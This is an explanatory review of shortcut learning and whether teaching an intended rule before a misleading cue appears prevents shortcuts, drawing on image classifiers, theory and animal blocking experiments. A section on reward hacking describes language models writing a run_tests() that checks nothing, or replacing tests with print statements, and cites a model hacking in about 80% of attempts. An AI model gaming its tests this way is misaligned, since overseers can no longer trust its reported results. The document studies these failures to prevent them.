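# Training order and shortcuts: teaching a model another solution before a misleading cue appears

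## Shortcuts, and the idea of teaching another solution first

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine learning model to get its training examples right by a rule other than the one its trainers intended. Such a rule works only while new cases resemble the training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. Image classifiers that recognised cows on pasture missed them on beaches because they had learned to detect grass. A system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scans, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate.

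Researchers also use the terms "spurious correlations" and "Clever Hans behaviour". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats these as names for the same underlying problem.

One proposed remedy is to change the order of training. The trainer first teaches the model the intended rule on examples without the misleading cue, and adds examples with the cue only later. By then the model already gives the right answers, and the hope is that training puts little pressure on it to learn anything else.

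### One task, two rules

One example is a set of images that each show one of four shapes filled with one of four textures, where the label is the shape. In the training images, texture is linked to shape, so circles are nearly always striped, squares are nearly always dotted, and so on. The match probability *p* measures the strength of this link as the chance that an image has the texture paired with its label. Texture predicts the label perfectly at *p* = 1 and is no help at *p* = 0.25, since there are four textures.

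The *intended solution* is the rule the trainer wants, which here is to read the shape. This rule still works when the textures change. Texture is a *cue*, a feature that predicts the label in training (or, in other settings, brings reward) but is not what the trainer cares about. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on such a cue, for example "striped means circle", and it fails when the cue no longer holds.

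Nothing in the images indicates that shape is the right feature to use. A trainer who wanted a texture classifier could use the same pictures and labels, and then shape would be the misleading cue. The 2024 survey gives a parallel example with photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the background is irrelevant if the trainer cares about the bird's appearance but is what matters if the trainer cares about habitat. Which cue is misleading depends on what the trainer wants, and at *p* = 1 the data do not indicate what that is.

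The usual check on a model, measuring its accuracy on a random held-out portion of the data, cannot separate the two rules because the held-out images have the same link between texture and shape. A model that classifies perfectly by shape scores 100%, and one that classifies perfectly by texture scores *p*. At *p* = 1 the two agree on every image, so this test can't tell them apart, however many images it uses. At *p* = 0.95 the texture model still scores 95%, the same as a shape model that misjudges one shape in twenty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using misleading cues alone, and that a model that does so can still score high on held-out data.

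A *conflict test* does separate them, using images, such as a dotted circle, for which the cue and the intended solution give different answers. The shape reader still scores 100% on these images, and the texture reader scores zero.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a task with four shapes and four textures in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. After ordinary training with a highly predictive texture, a small convolutional network, the classic design for image recognition, scored 89.4% on images that kept the training link between shape and texture. On conflict images it scored 5.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it gave the label that went with the texture on 87.9% of them. A small transformer, a newer design, scored 100% on the matched images and 3.8% on the conflict images.

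The test comes from work on photographs, where it is harder to interpret. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used an image-blending technique to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Across 1,280 such images, when people correctly named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes this measure as *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ), where *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of shape and texture answers. The measure excludes images where the model names neither, so a model that recognises very little can still get a high score.

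Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the blended images because the pasted textures include colour and bits of outline, and because they cover the background as well as the object, which gives texture too much of the picture. When they instead suppressed one kind of information at a time, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% with local shape scrambled. A conflict test therefore shows which feature a model favours when two conflict, but may not show what the model depends on in ordinary pictures. The toy task avoids much of this difficulty because the experimenter can set shape and texture independently.

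### How training works

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training uses a measure of error, the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. *Gradient descent* works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times on small batches of examples. This strengthens whatever reduces the loss at that moment, whether or not the trainer intended the network to use it. With the usual loss for classification, an example changes the weights less as the error on it shrinks, and hardly at all once the network gives the right label with near certainty.

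A *training stage* is a stretch of training in which the mix of examples, or the scoring method, stays the same. A *curriculum* is a plan for what a model trains on and when. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of language models that learn to program, defines a curriculum as the set of training problems together with their order. A two-stage curriculum for the toy task could start with a cue-free stage at *p* = 0.25, in which texture is visible but useless, and then move to a cue stage at *p* = 1.

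In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from scores rather than from correct answers. The model makes an attempt, a procedure assigns it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it sets how likely each possible action is in a given situation. One sampled attempt is a *rollout*. For language models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy writes completions to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and gradient steps based on those scores update the policy. In programming tasks, automatic tests can score the completions.

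### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is earning reward through a flaw in how the task is scored, without doing the task. Deng and colleagues studied it by giving language models programming problems with a note that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but they did not show the function. A model could write its own run_tests() next to its solution, and the scoring program would then run the model's version. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the model-written ones earned 3 more. A model could therefore get full marks for a wrong answer by writing a run_tests() that checks nothing. Wu and Tang (2026) built a similar setting in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where two small language models learned to replace the tests with print statements that pass regardless of whether the solution is correct.

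The loophole plays the same role here as texture does in the toy task. A model that rewrites the tests can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem, just as a model that reads texture can match the held-back accuracy of one that reads shape. The real tests serve as the conflict test, because a hacked solution passes its own checks but fails the real ones. Geirhos and colleagues drew the same connection in 2020, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies the idea of reward hacking to shortcut learning, counting the pneumonia classifier as an example.

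Reward hacking is still a problem in recent models. Rogero cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of software tasks. Anthropic, which makes the model, has written that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

One large difference between the two settings is that texture is present in every image, whereas a loophole yields no reward until a rollout happens to use it. How strongly training then reinforces the loophole depends on the other rollouts' rewards. Both coding studies used a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several rollouts for the same problem and measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem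 under Deng and colleagues' scoring. Fifteen compile but fail the tests, for a reward of 0.5 each, and one rewrites the tests, for a reward of 3.5. The average is about 0.69, and the hack is nearly four standard deviations above it, so training pushes strongly towards hacking. If the other fifteen attempts instead solve the problem honestly, all sixteen rewards are 3.5, so the hack is no better than average and training does not reinforce it.

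The proposed remedy aims for the second case, but that case arises only on problems the model can already solve, and even there, using the hack has no downside for the model.

### The argument in five premises

Here, the *competing solution* is whatever the trainer teaches the model before the misleading cue appears. It is usually the intended solution.

1. When a model learns the cue and the intended solution together, the more salient one wins. Salience is how easily a learner picks up a feature, which is a separate matter from how well the feature predicts the outcome. A network could settle on texture at *p* = 0.95 even though shape predicts the label better.
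2. A learner that already succeeds has little reason to learn a new cue. Gradient descent runs on error, and little error remains. Animal psychologists know a related effect as blocking, in which an animal that already predicts food from a light may fail to learn about a second signal.
3. The protection lasts for as long as the cue stays available. Small errors never vanish completely, and a long cue stage gives them time to add up.
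4. The same holds when the learner has to discover the cue by exploring, as it must with a loophole.
5. The trainer can teach the intended solution without the cue.

If all five are true, a model first trained without the cue should pass the conflict test even after long training with the cue present. If one is false, the whole argument does not necessarily fail, and the effect depends on which one it is. If the first is false for some task, the model may learn the intended solution without help, and the remedy is unnecessary there. If the third is false, the remedy only delays the shortcut, which could still be useful when training ends soon enough. The fourth matters only for reinforcement learning.

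The fifth looks trivial in the toy task, where the experimenter can shuffle the textures. For coding, it requires a supply of problems with sound tests, and a trainer who could write sound tests for every problem would have no loophole to worry about. So the remedy is most useful when only some tasks can be scored soundly. It is even less clear what a cue-free stage would look like when the intended solution is a set of values, as in a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

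The following sections test these premises against results from animals, image classifiers, reinforcement learning agents and language models. There is little doubt that training order can matter, since Deng and colleagues found that rearranging the same programming problems changed how soon hacking took over.

### Order, content and visibility

A trainer might make texture harder to see, change which images the training set includes, or change the order of the images. These are different approaches, but they are easy to confuse.

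A cue-free stage has to break the link between texture and label. Making texture harder to see does little by itself, because a faint texture can still predict the label. Park and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits drawn in textures, fitting simple classifiers on fixed image representations. With ten classes and a texture that matched the digit only at chance, the classifiers got 58.9% of conflict images right. When texture predicted the digit perfectly, they got 0.5% right, and degrading the training images without breaking that link raised the figure only to 3.8%.

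Changing the images can break that link without staging the training. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in a large photograph collection with the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers on the conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. Texture was uninformative throughout training, so the result is evidence about the content of the training data, not its order.

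Order is the hardest of the three to isolate. Suppose a trainer shows a model 5,000 images at *p* = 0.25, then 5,000 at *p* = 1. If this model does better on the conflict test than one trained on 10,000 images at *p* = 1, the order may not be the cause, because the first model also saw thousands of images in which texture was misleading. The fair comparison is with a model trained on the same 10,000 images in shuffled order. In that mixture, texture matches the label 62.5% of the time throughout training, so relying on it keeps producing errors that gradient descent corrects. Shuffling could well protect against the shortcut better than staging does.

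## Which cues a model picks when everything is learned together

Premise 1 is that a model relies on the more salient feature when the cue and the intended solution are both present from the first step of training. There is good evidence for this in small networks and a fairly exact account of the mechanism. But examples that contradict the cue can later shift the model toward the intended solution, and a network whose answers follow the cue has often learned the intended feature as well.

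### Predictiveness and salience

How well a feature predicts the label depends only on the data. In the toy task, it is *p* for texture and 100% for shape. Salience also depends on the learner, so measuring it requires an experiment.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether networks rely on an easy feature or a hard one, using strings of 32 binary digits. Half the digits carried the easy feature, which a weighted sum can compute. The other half carried the hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or (XOR), the operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. No weighted sum can compute it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. Hermann and Lampinen trained five-layer networks on 256 examples, then tested each feature on data where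 the other was uninformative. The networks used the hard feature when the easy one was barely predictive. When the easy feature's match rate reached 80%, they preferred it, although the hard feature would have led to half as many mistakes.

A second experiment used images that varied in shape, texture and colour, with two of the three predicting the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Even before training, a simple linear classifier could read colour most accurately from a network's activations, followed by shape and then texture. Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite order for shape and texture in photographs. A feature's salience therefore depends on the set of images, and networks do not always prefer texture.

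In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) turned salience into a quantity that an experimenter can set, which they called "availability". They built each synthetic example from two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the cue. A feature's predictiveness is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label. To create the input, they multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors. Amplification makes a feature larger in the input without adding information about the label.

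Because the two features are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would put some weight on the cue. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more networks relied on the cue than that classifier would. When both features were 90% predictive, networks over-relied on the more amplified one. They still over-relied on the cue when it was only 85% predictive but had 64 times the amplification, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it. They also learn an amplified feature faster, but the best balance between two features doesn't depend on their scale, so later training can correct the early imbalance.

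The theory predicts that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a* × *μ*. Here *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* measures how far apart it puts the two classes. A feature that is 90% predictive has *μ* = 1.28, and one that is 85% predictive has *μ* = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that predictor's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the stronger one's. The derivation assumes very wide networks and tightly clustered data, so the exact figure can't be assumed to hold for real networks, but it shows how a modest difference in salience can outweigh a modest difference in predictiveness.

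In images, enlarging an object works like amplifying a feature. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger object even when it was the worse predictor. In photographs of land and water birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network classify more birds correctly when the background didn't match the bird. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measured predictivity and availability on the bird photographs and on a collection of celebrity faces. The labelling that a pretrained ResNet-18 learned was less predictive than the true labelling but more available.

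### Simplicity bias

Researchers often describe these results as *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues in which each input joined two pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either picture was enough to identify the class. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the vehicle was replaced. Neither larger networks nor the usual forms of regularization reduced this dependence. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports a milder bias in people, who learned a simple rule first and its exceptions only later. A simple-to-complex curriculum reduced the bias.

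*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference by treating learning as compression. A learner describes a rule and then lists corrections for the labels the rule gets wrong, and the best rule is the one that makes the total shortest. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no label, the texture rule takes 100 bits to describe and fails on 5% of images, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and never fails. Correcting the texture rule takes about 0.29 bits per image, so texture gives the shorter total up to roughly 3,100 images, and shape does beyond that. If the texture rule never fails, it gives the shorter total however much data there is. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that the features networks relied on changed with the amount of data as this account predicts. The account also predicts that less data can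 be safer when the misleading cue is the more complicated one.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training and not only afterwards, reviews evidence that networks learn differences in averages before subtler statistics, and that language models learn early on to predict a word from the one before it. It points out that networks may favour such patterns because they are common, not because they are simple. If so, a complicated cue that appears in every training example might be just as dangerous as a simple one.

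### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature first can do harm because the network may then fail to learn the others. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features hinder the learning of rare ones.

The mechanism follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In a version of the toy task with two shapes and two textures, let *q* be the probability the network gives to an image's correct label. The image's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − *q*, and this same factor scales the gradient contribution from every feature in the image.

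At the start *q* is 0.5 everywhere, so shape and texture both receive a factor of 0.5. Texture is more salient, so its weights grow sooner. Once texture alone has raised *q* to 0.99, the factor is 0.01. The push towards learning shape has then fallen to a fiftieth of its original size, although the network has learned nothing about shape, because learning texture has removed most of the error that would have trained it to use shape. Animal psychologists call a similar effect overshadowing.

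That calculation assumes texture is always right. If texture is wrong on one image in twenty, a network that relies on it is confidently wrong on those images, and the factor there is about 0.99. The average push towards shape over all images is then 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.059. This is roughly an eighth of the starting value, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the images where texture misleads.

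Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect with points in a plane, where two classes curve around each other. A network with 500 hidden units normally learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers all failed to restore the curved boundary.

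They also proved a general version. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They showed this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength partly share their training examples. The proof covers two-class problems and networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training.

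Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident, so its errors stay large enough for it to keep learning from other features. On celebrity photographs where hair colour was the label and gender the misleading cue, it raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 40% to 83%. On coloured digits whose link between colour and label reversed at test time, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The digit result is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it looks. Because of deliberate label errors, digit shape predicted only 75% of the training labels, while colour predicted 85% on average, so this difference alone could explain a preference for colour, without any difference in salience. The researchers also tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions.

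The penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned the digits. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem with shortcuts to studying a chess book in which a red arrow marks each best move. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but a learner who can follow them has no reason to learn chess.

Starvation is probably not the only reason networks favour shortcuts. Lim and colleagues proved that a linear network can keep favouring a shortcut even under a very strong penalty of this kind, when most training examples cluster around the cue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts* adds that networks sometimes learn shortcuts that are not inherently easier than the intended rule, for example when the relevant features are noisier.

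### A proof for exclusive-or

The wide-network assumption leaves out the new features that real networks build as they train, which are much of what makes them useful. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result without this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input in this setting is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two numbers, meaning +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except on a fraction *λ* of the examples, so a small *λ* means a strong cue (in the two-class toy task, *λ* would be 1 − *p*). The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent trains both layers together on fresh examples at every step.

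Their main theorem covers an extreme cue, for which *λ* shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. After on the order of log(*d*)/*η* steps, where *η* is the step size, the network is almost surely right on nearly every example where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on nearly every example where they disagree. As *d* grows, the two accuracies tend to 100% and zero. Earlier work had shown that about the same amount of training is enough to learn XOR when the data contain no cue. The cue therefore prevents the network from learning a rule that it could otherwise have learned in the time available.

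The proof tracks how fast the network's weights on the cue and on XOR grow. While all the weights are tiny, each step adds a fixed amount to a neuron's weight on the cue, plus an amount proportional to the weight already there, so the weight soon grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar exponential rate, but the fixed amount is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the cue gets roughly a hundredfold head start. In the second and much longer phase, the cue decides nearly every answer. The network becomes confident on the examples where the cue is right, and the bound on how fast XOR can grow shrinks exponentially with that confidence. XOR was already learned more slowly than the cue, but now the cue actively suppresses it because the error on those examples vanishes, as in gradient starvation.

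A weaker cue changes the outcome. The cue's weight stops growing once the network's confidence, measured by its raw output, reaches log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), where the examples that contradict the cue reduce the weight as strongly as the others increase it. If *λ* stays constant as *d* grows, the weight can overshoot this level and then fall, so the cue interferes less with learning XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs, ten neurons and a large enough *λ*, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, while the rest continued to respond to the cue and never disappeared.

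LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they calculate when XOR overtakes the cue in a simplified model of one neuron. In that model, XOR grows at the rate 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), where *λ* is the fraction of examples on which the cue is wrong. The rate is 0.40 when the cue is wrong on 10% of examples, 0.091 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%, so XOR takes roughly thirty times as long to overtake the cue at 0.1% as at 10%. Premise 1 is well supported for cues that almost never fail. For less reliable cues, whether the model relies on the cue or on XOR may depend on when training stops.

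### Features that a network learns but does not use

A network that fails a conflict test may still have learned the intended feature. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for a simple model, that ordinary training learns the intended feature and the misleading cue at the same time, and that the stronger one dominates the output. *From the Loss Landscape* finds that even in the test with digits and vehicles, the leading components of trained networks respond to the vehicle half.

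This makes it possible to repair a classifier with little computation. The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. In *last-layer retraining*, the trainer freezes those earlier layers and fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and found that networks trained on birds with misleading backgrounds had learned the birds almost as well as networks trained without those backgrounds. The separate groups of neurons in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that retraining can work because the new last layer can give more weight to one group and less to the other.

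The benefit of last-layer retraining comes mostly from the balance of the new examples. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no gain when the retraining set had the same imbalance as the original data, and large gains when it was better balanced. A better score also doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retrained models could improve on the group they had handled worst and still be susceptible to misleading cues.

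The repair also fails if the earlier layers never learned the intended feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary digits, a classifier could reliably recover the hard feature from the network only when the network was using it. In some of their image experiments, the feature the network did not come to rely on was harder to recover after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022), the learned features are guaranteed to be good enough only if the intended feature is less noisy than the cue, so the guarantee does not cover a texture that always matches the label.

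Pretraining may account for part of the disagreement. Hermann and Lampinen's networks started from random weights, whereas Hill and colleagues' image classifiers had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they probably had useful features for birds from the start. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) studied how pretraining, the type of model and regularization affect what a new last layer can recover. On natural images, models with better ordinary accuracy generally had better features for retraining the last layer. But pretraining doesn't remove the bias, since Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained networks also relied too heavily on backgrounds.

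### Choosing which cue to hold back

A trainer who plans a cue-free stage has to know or guess which cue the model would otherwise pick. Intuition is a poor guide when salience varies with the images, the architecture and the pretraining. Hermann and Lampinen suggest checking what a linear classifier can read from the network before training starts, which takes little compute. For a pretrained model, the equivalent would be to run this check just before training on the new task. Lim and colleagues' measure of availability serves a similar purpose, although they note that it can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. Both checks work only for cues that somebody has thought of and can label.

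A wrong guess could make the cue-free stage counterproductive. Suppose the trainer shuffles the textures in the toy task but overlooks that most of the circles are red and most of the squares are blue. Colour was the most salient feature in Hermann and Lampinen's images, so the network would probably learn it during the cue-free stage and enter the cue stage already relying on a shortcut.

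## Blocking: why a late cue can be ignored

Holding a cue back helps only if a learner that already succeeds has little reason to learn a new cue (premise 2). Psychologists have studied this in animals since the late 1960s, when Leon Kamin found that rats could fail to learn about a signal that reliably came before a shock. This effect, called *blocking*, follows from a simple learning rule that is also a form of gradient descent. It has been harder to reproduce in animals than textbooks suggest, and the likely reasons for the failures can help a trainer judge when to expect blocking.

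### Kamin's rats

*Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes Kamin's original experiment, which used rats that had learned to press a bar for occasional food. One group had 16 trials in which an 80-decibel noise came before a brief foot shock, then 8 trials in which the noise and an overhead light came on together before the shock. A second group had only the 8 combined trials. Kamin then turned on the light alone and watched whether the rats kept pressing, since frightened rats press less.

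The measure was the *suppression ratio*, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and an equally long period just before it. A rat that ignores the signal presses as often as before and scores 0.5, and a rat that stops completely scores 0. When the light came on, the rats that had only the combined trials scored about 0.05, or one press during the light for every 19 before it. The rats that had learned about the noise first scored 0.45, or nine presses for every 11. Both groups had experienced the same eight pairings of light and shock, but only the rats without the earlier noise training had learned to fear the light. Kamin proposed that learning requires surprise, and that the noise had already made the shock unsurprising.

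In another experiment, Kamin presented a quieter noise, at 50 decibels, together with the light from the start. The rats showed almost no fear of the noise on its own, with a ratio of 0.45, although rats trained with only that noise could learn to fear it. This is *overshadowing*, in which animals learn mostly about the more salient of two cues. Gradient starvation is the corresponding effect in neural networks.

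Blocking gives a cue the same advantage through earlier training. The loud noise and the light were about equally salient, since rats needed around eight pairings to learn either one alone. Kamin found that either one could block the other. The proposed remedy for shortcuts in effect uses blocking to prevent overshadowing.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give it in roughly this form, for the change in a cue X after one trial:

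Δ*V*ₓ = *α*ₓ*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *V*ₓ is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome. *α*ₓ is the cue's salience, and *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, such as the shock. *λ* is the outcome that occurred, usually 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent. Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial, so the bracket is the *residual*, the part of the outcome that the learner did not predict.

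The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces blocking because it subtracts the summed strength of all the cues present from the outcome. The cues share this one residual, so once training with the noise has reduced it to zero, the light gains no strength. Earlier rules compared the outcome with each cue's own strength, so the light would have gained strength at full speed whatever the noise predicted.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is gradient descent on half the squared residual, ½(*λ* − Σ*V*)². Raising the strength of any cue that is present lowers this loss at a rate equal to the residual, so gradient descent adds the residual, multiplied by a step size of *α*ₓ*β*, to that cue's strength. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto noted in 1981 that this is the same rule Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960, known in engineering as the delta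 rule. Blocking therefore follows from the arithmetic of training a linear model on squared error.

### Two features, one target

Suppose a linear model receives an intended feature with value 1 and a cue with value 3. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results, and the target output is 1. In a conflict case, the cue's value is −3 but the target is still 1.

If both features are present from the start and both weights begin at zero, each step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength. The weights therefore grow in the ratio 1 to 3 and stop at 0.1 and 0.3, where the output reaches 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The cue supplies nine-tenths of the output because its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of that weight has three times the effect. In the conflict case the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

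Suppose the model trains on the intended feature first, with the cue absent, until that feature's weight is 1. When the cue appears, the output already equals the target, so the residual is zero and neither weight changes. The conflict case scores 1. On ordinary cases, where the cue agrees with the intended feature, both models give the same output.

If the trainer stops the first stage early, when the weight is 0.8, a residual of 0.2 remains when the cue appears. The two features divide this residual in the same proportions as they divided the whole target before, so the cue supplies 0.18 and the intended feature gains 0.02. The final weights are 0.82 and 0.06, and the conflict case scores 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. In general, a first stage that ends with weight *a* gives a conflict score of 1.8*a* − 0.8. This is positive once *a* exceeds about 0.44, so even a half-finished first stage would give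 the correct sign.

In this example the protection never wears off, because the cue can gain no more than the residual left from the first stage. The loss that classifiers normally use never brings the residual all the way to zero, so with that loss the protection may not last through long training.

### Attention, and learning that does not show

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that blocking happens because animals stop paying attention to the redundant cue. On this account, a cue's salience changes with experience, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats it as fixed. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) implements a version in which a cue loses salience if predictions from that cue alone have a larger error than predictions from the other cues without it. In Kamin's experiment, the noise predicts the shock well and the light does not predict it at all, so the light loses salience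 and the rats learn little about it.

The two accounts make different predictions about the first trial on which the cues appear together. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts blocking on that trial because the residual is already small. Mackintosh's account predicts that the animal will learn about the new cue normally on that trial and ignore it only from the second, because it needs at least one trial to discover that the cue is redundant. If the outcome later changes and the residual returns, the new cue should gain strength at its usual speed under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which keeps its salience fixed, but slowly under Mackintosh's account, in which it has lost salience.

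Ordinary gradient descent on a linear model behaves like the first account, so the protection would last only as long as the intended solution kept working. Networks with several layers behave more like Mackintosh's account, in which a cue's salience changes. A feature with tiny weights in one layer passes little signal to the next, so the network learns it slowly, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's exclusive-or network.

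A third account, the comparator hypothesis, is that animals learn about the redundant cue but the stronger cue masks their response to it. Sosa and Treviño cite evidence from overshadowing, where repeatedly presenting the stronger cue without the outcome can restore responses to the weaker one. If blocking worked this way in a network, the network would still learn the shortcut and could start using it when the intended solution weakened. This would be the reverse of what happens in networks that learn an intended feature but answer by the cue.

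Experiments on crickets provide some of the best evidence for the residual. *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* (Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami, 2015) describes giving thirsty crickets water together with an odour, a visual pattern or both. Some crickets had four trials with the pattern, then four with the pattern and odour together. They later showed a much weaker preference for the odour than crickets that had received the pattern and the water separately in the first stage. Training with the odour first also blocked learning about the pattern. This took a single odour trial in the first stage, since crickets learn odours more readily than patterns.

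The crucial test used four trials with the pattern alone, followed by only one with both the pattern and the odour. Preference for the odour increased significantly in the control crickets, but not in crickets for which the pattern had predicted water. That counts against Mackintosh's account. The crickets that showed no significant increase still moved their mouthparts as they do when they smell food, so they had noticed the odour.

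Terao and colleagues then found blocking with only one cue. They gave crickets a drug that blocks the receptors for octopamine, a chemical that signals reward in insects, and paired an odour with water four times. One more pairing the next day, without the drug, produced no significant learning in these crickets, but it did in crickets that had received the drug, the odour and the water unpaired. They interpret this to mean that the drug had stopped the crickets from learning to prefer the odour but not from learning to expect water, so the water was no longer surprising. Explanations based on competition between two cues do not fit this result. However, their interpretation depends on a specific model of the cricket's nervous system. They also note that attempts to find blocking in fruit flies had failed and that results in honeybees were not robust.

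### Fifteen failures

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported fifteen experiments with mice and rats, none of which found blocking. Ten used fear of shock and five used food. In each, one group learned that a cue A predicted the outcome, while a control group learned the same about a different cue, B. Both groups were then trained with A and a new cue X together, and were tested on X alone. The last experiment, which used 60 rats and a preregistered plan, was an exact replication of a published experiment that had found blocking.

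Kamin's experimental rats had received 24 shocks by the time of the test and his control rats only eight, so experience with shocks could have contributed to the difference between the groups. Unlike Kamin's control group, the one in these experiments is trained on B, which removes this imbalance.

In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that most of the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, A and X were both sounds. According to several recent theories, animals tend to treat two similar cues together as a new whole, so what they know about A transfers only partly to the combination, and part of the outcome remains unpredicted. Fear or expectation can also spread directly from A to a similar X. In three other experiments, the control animals barely responded to X, so there was almost no response for blocking to reduce.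 The remaining two failures, both in mice, were surprising. Soto suggests that the added tone in those experiments was more salient than the light meant to block it.

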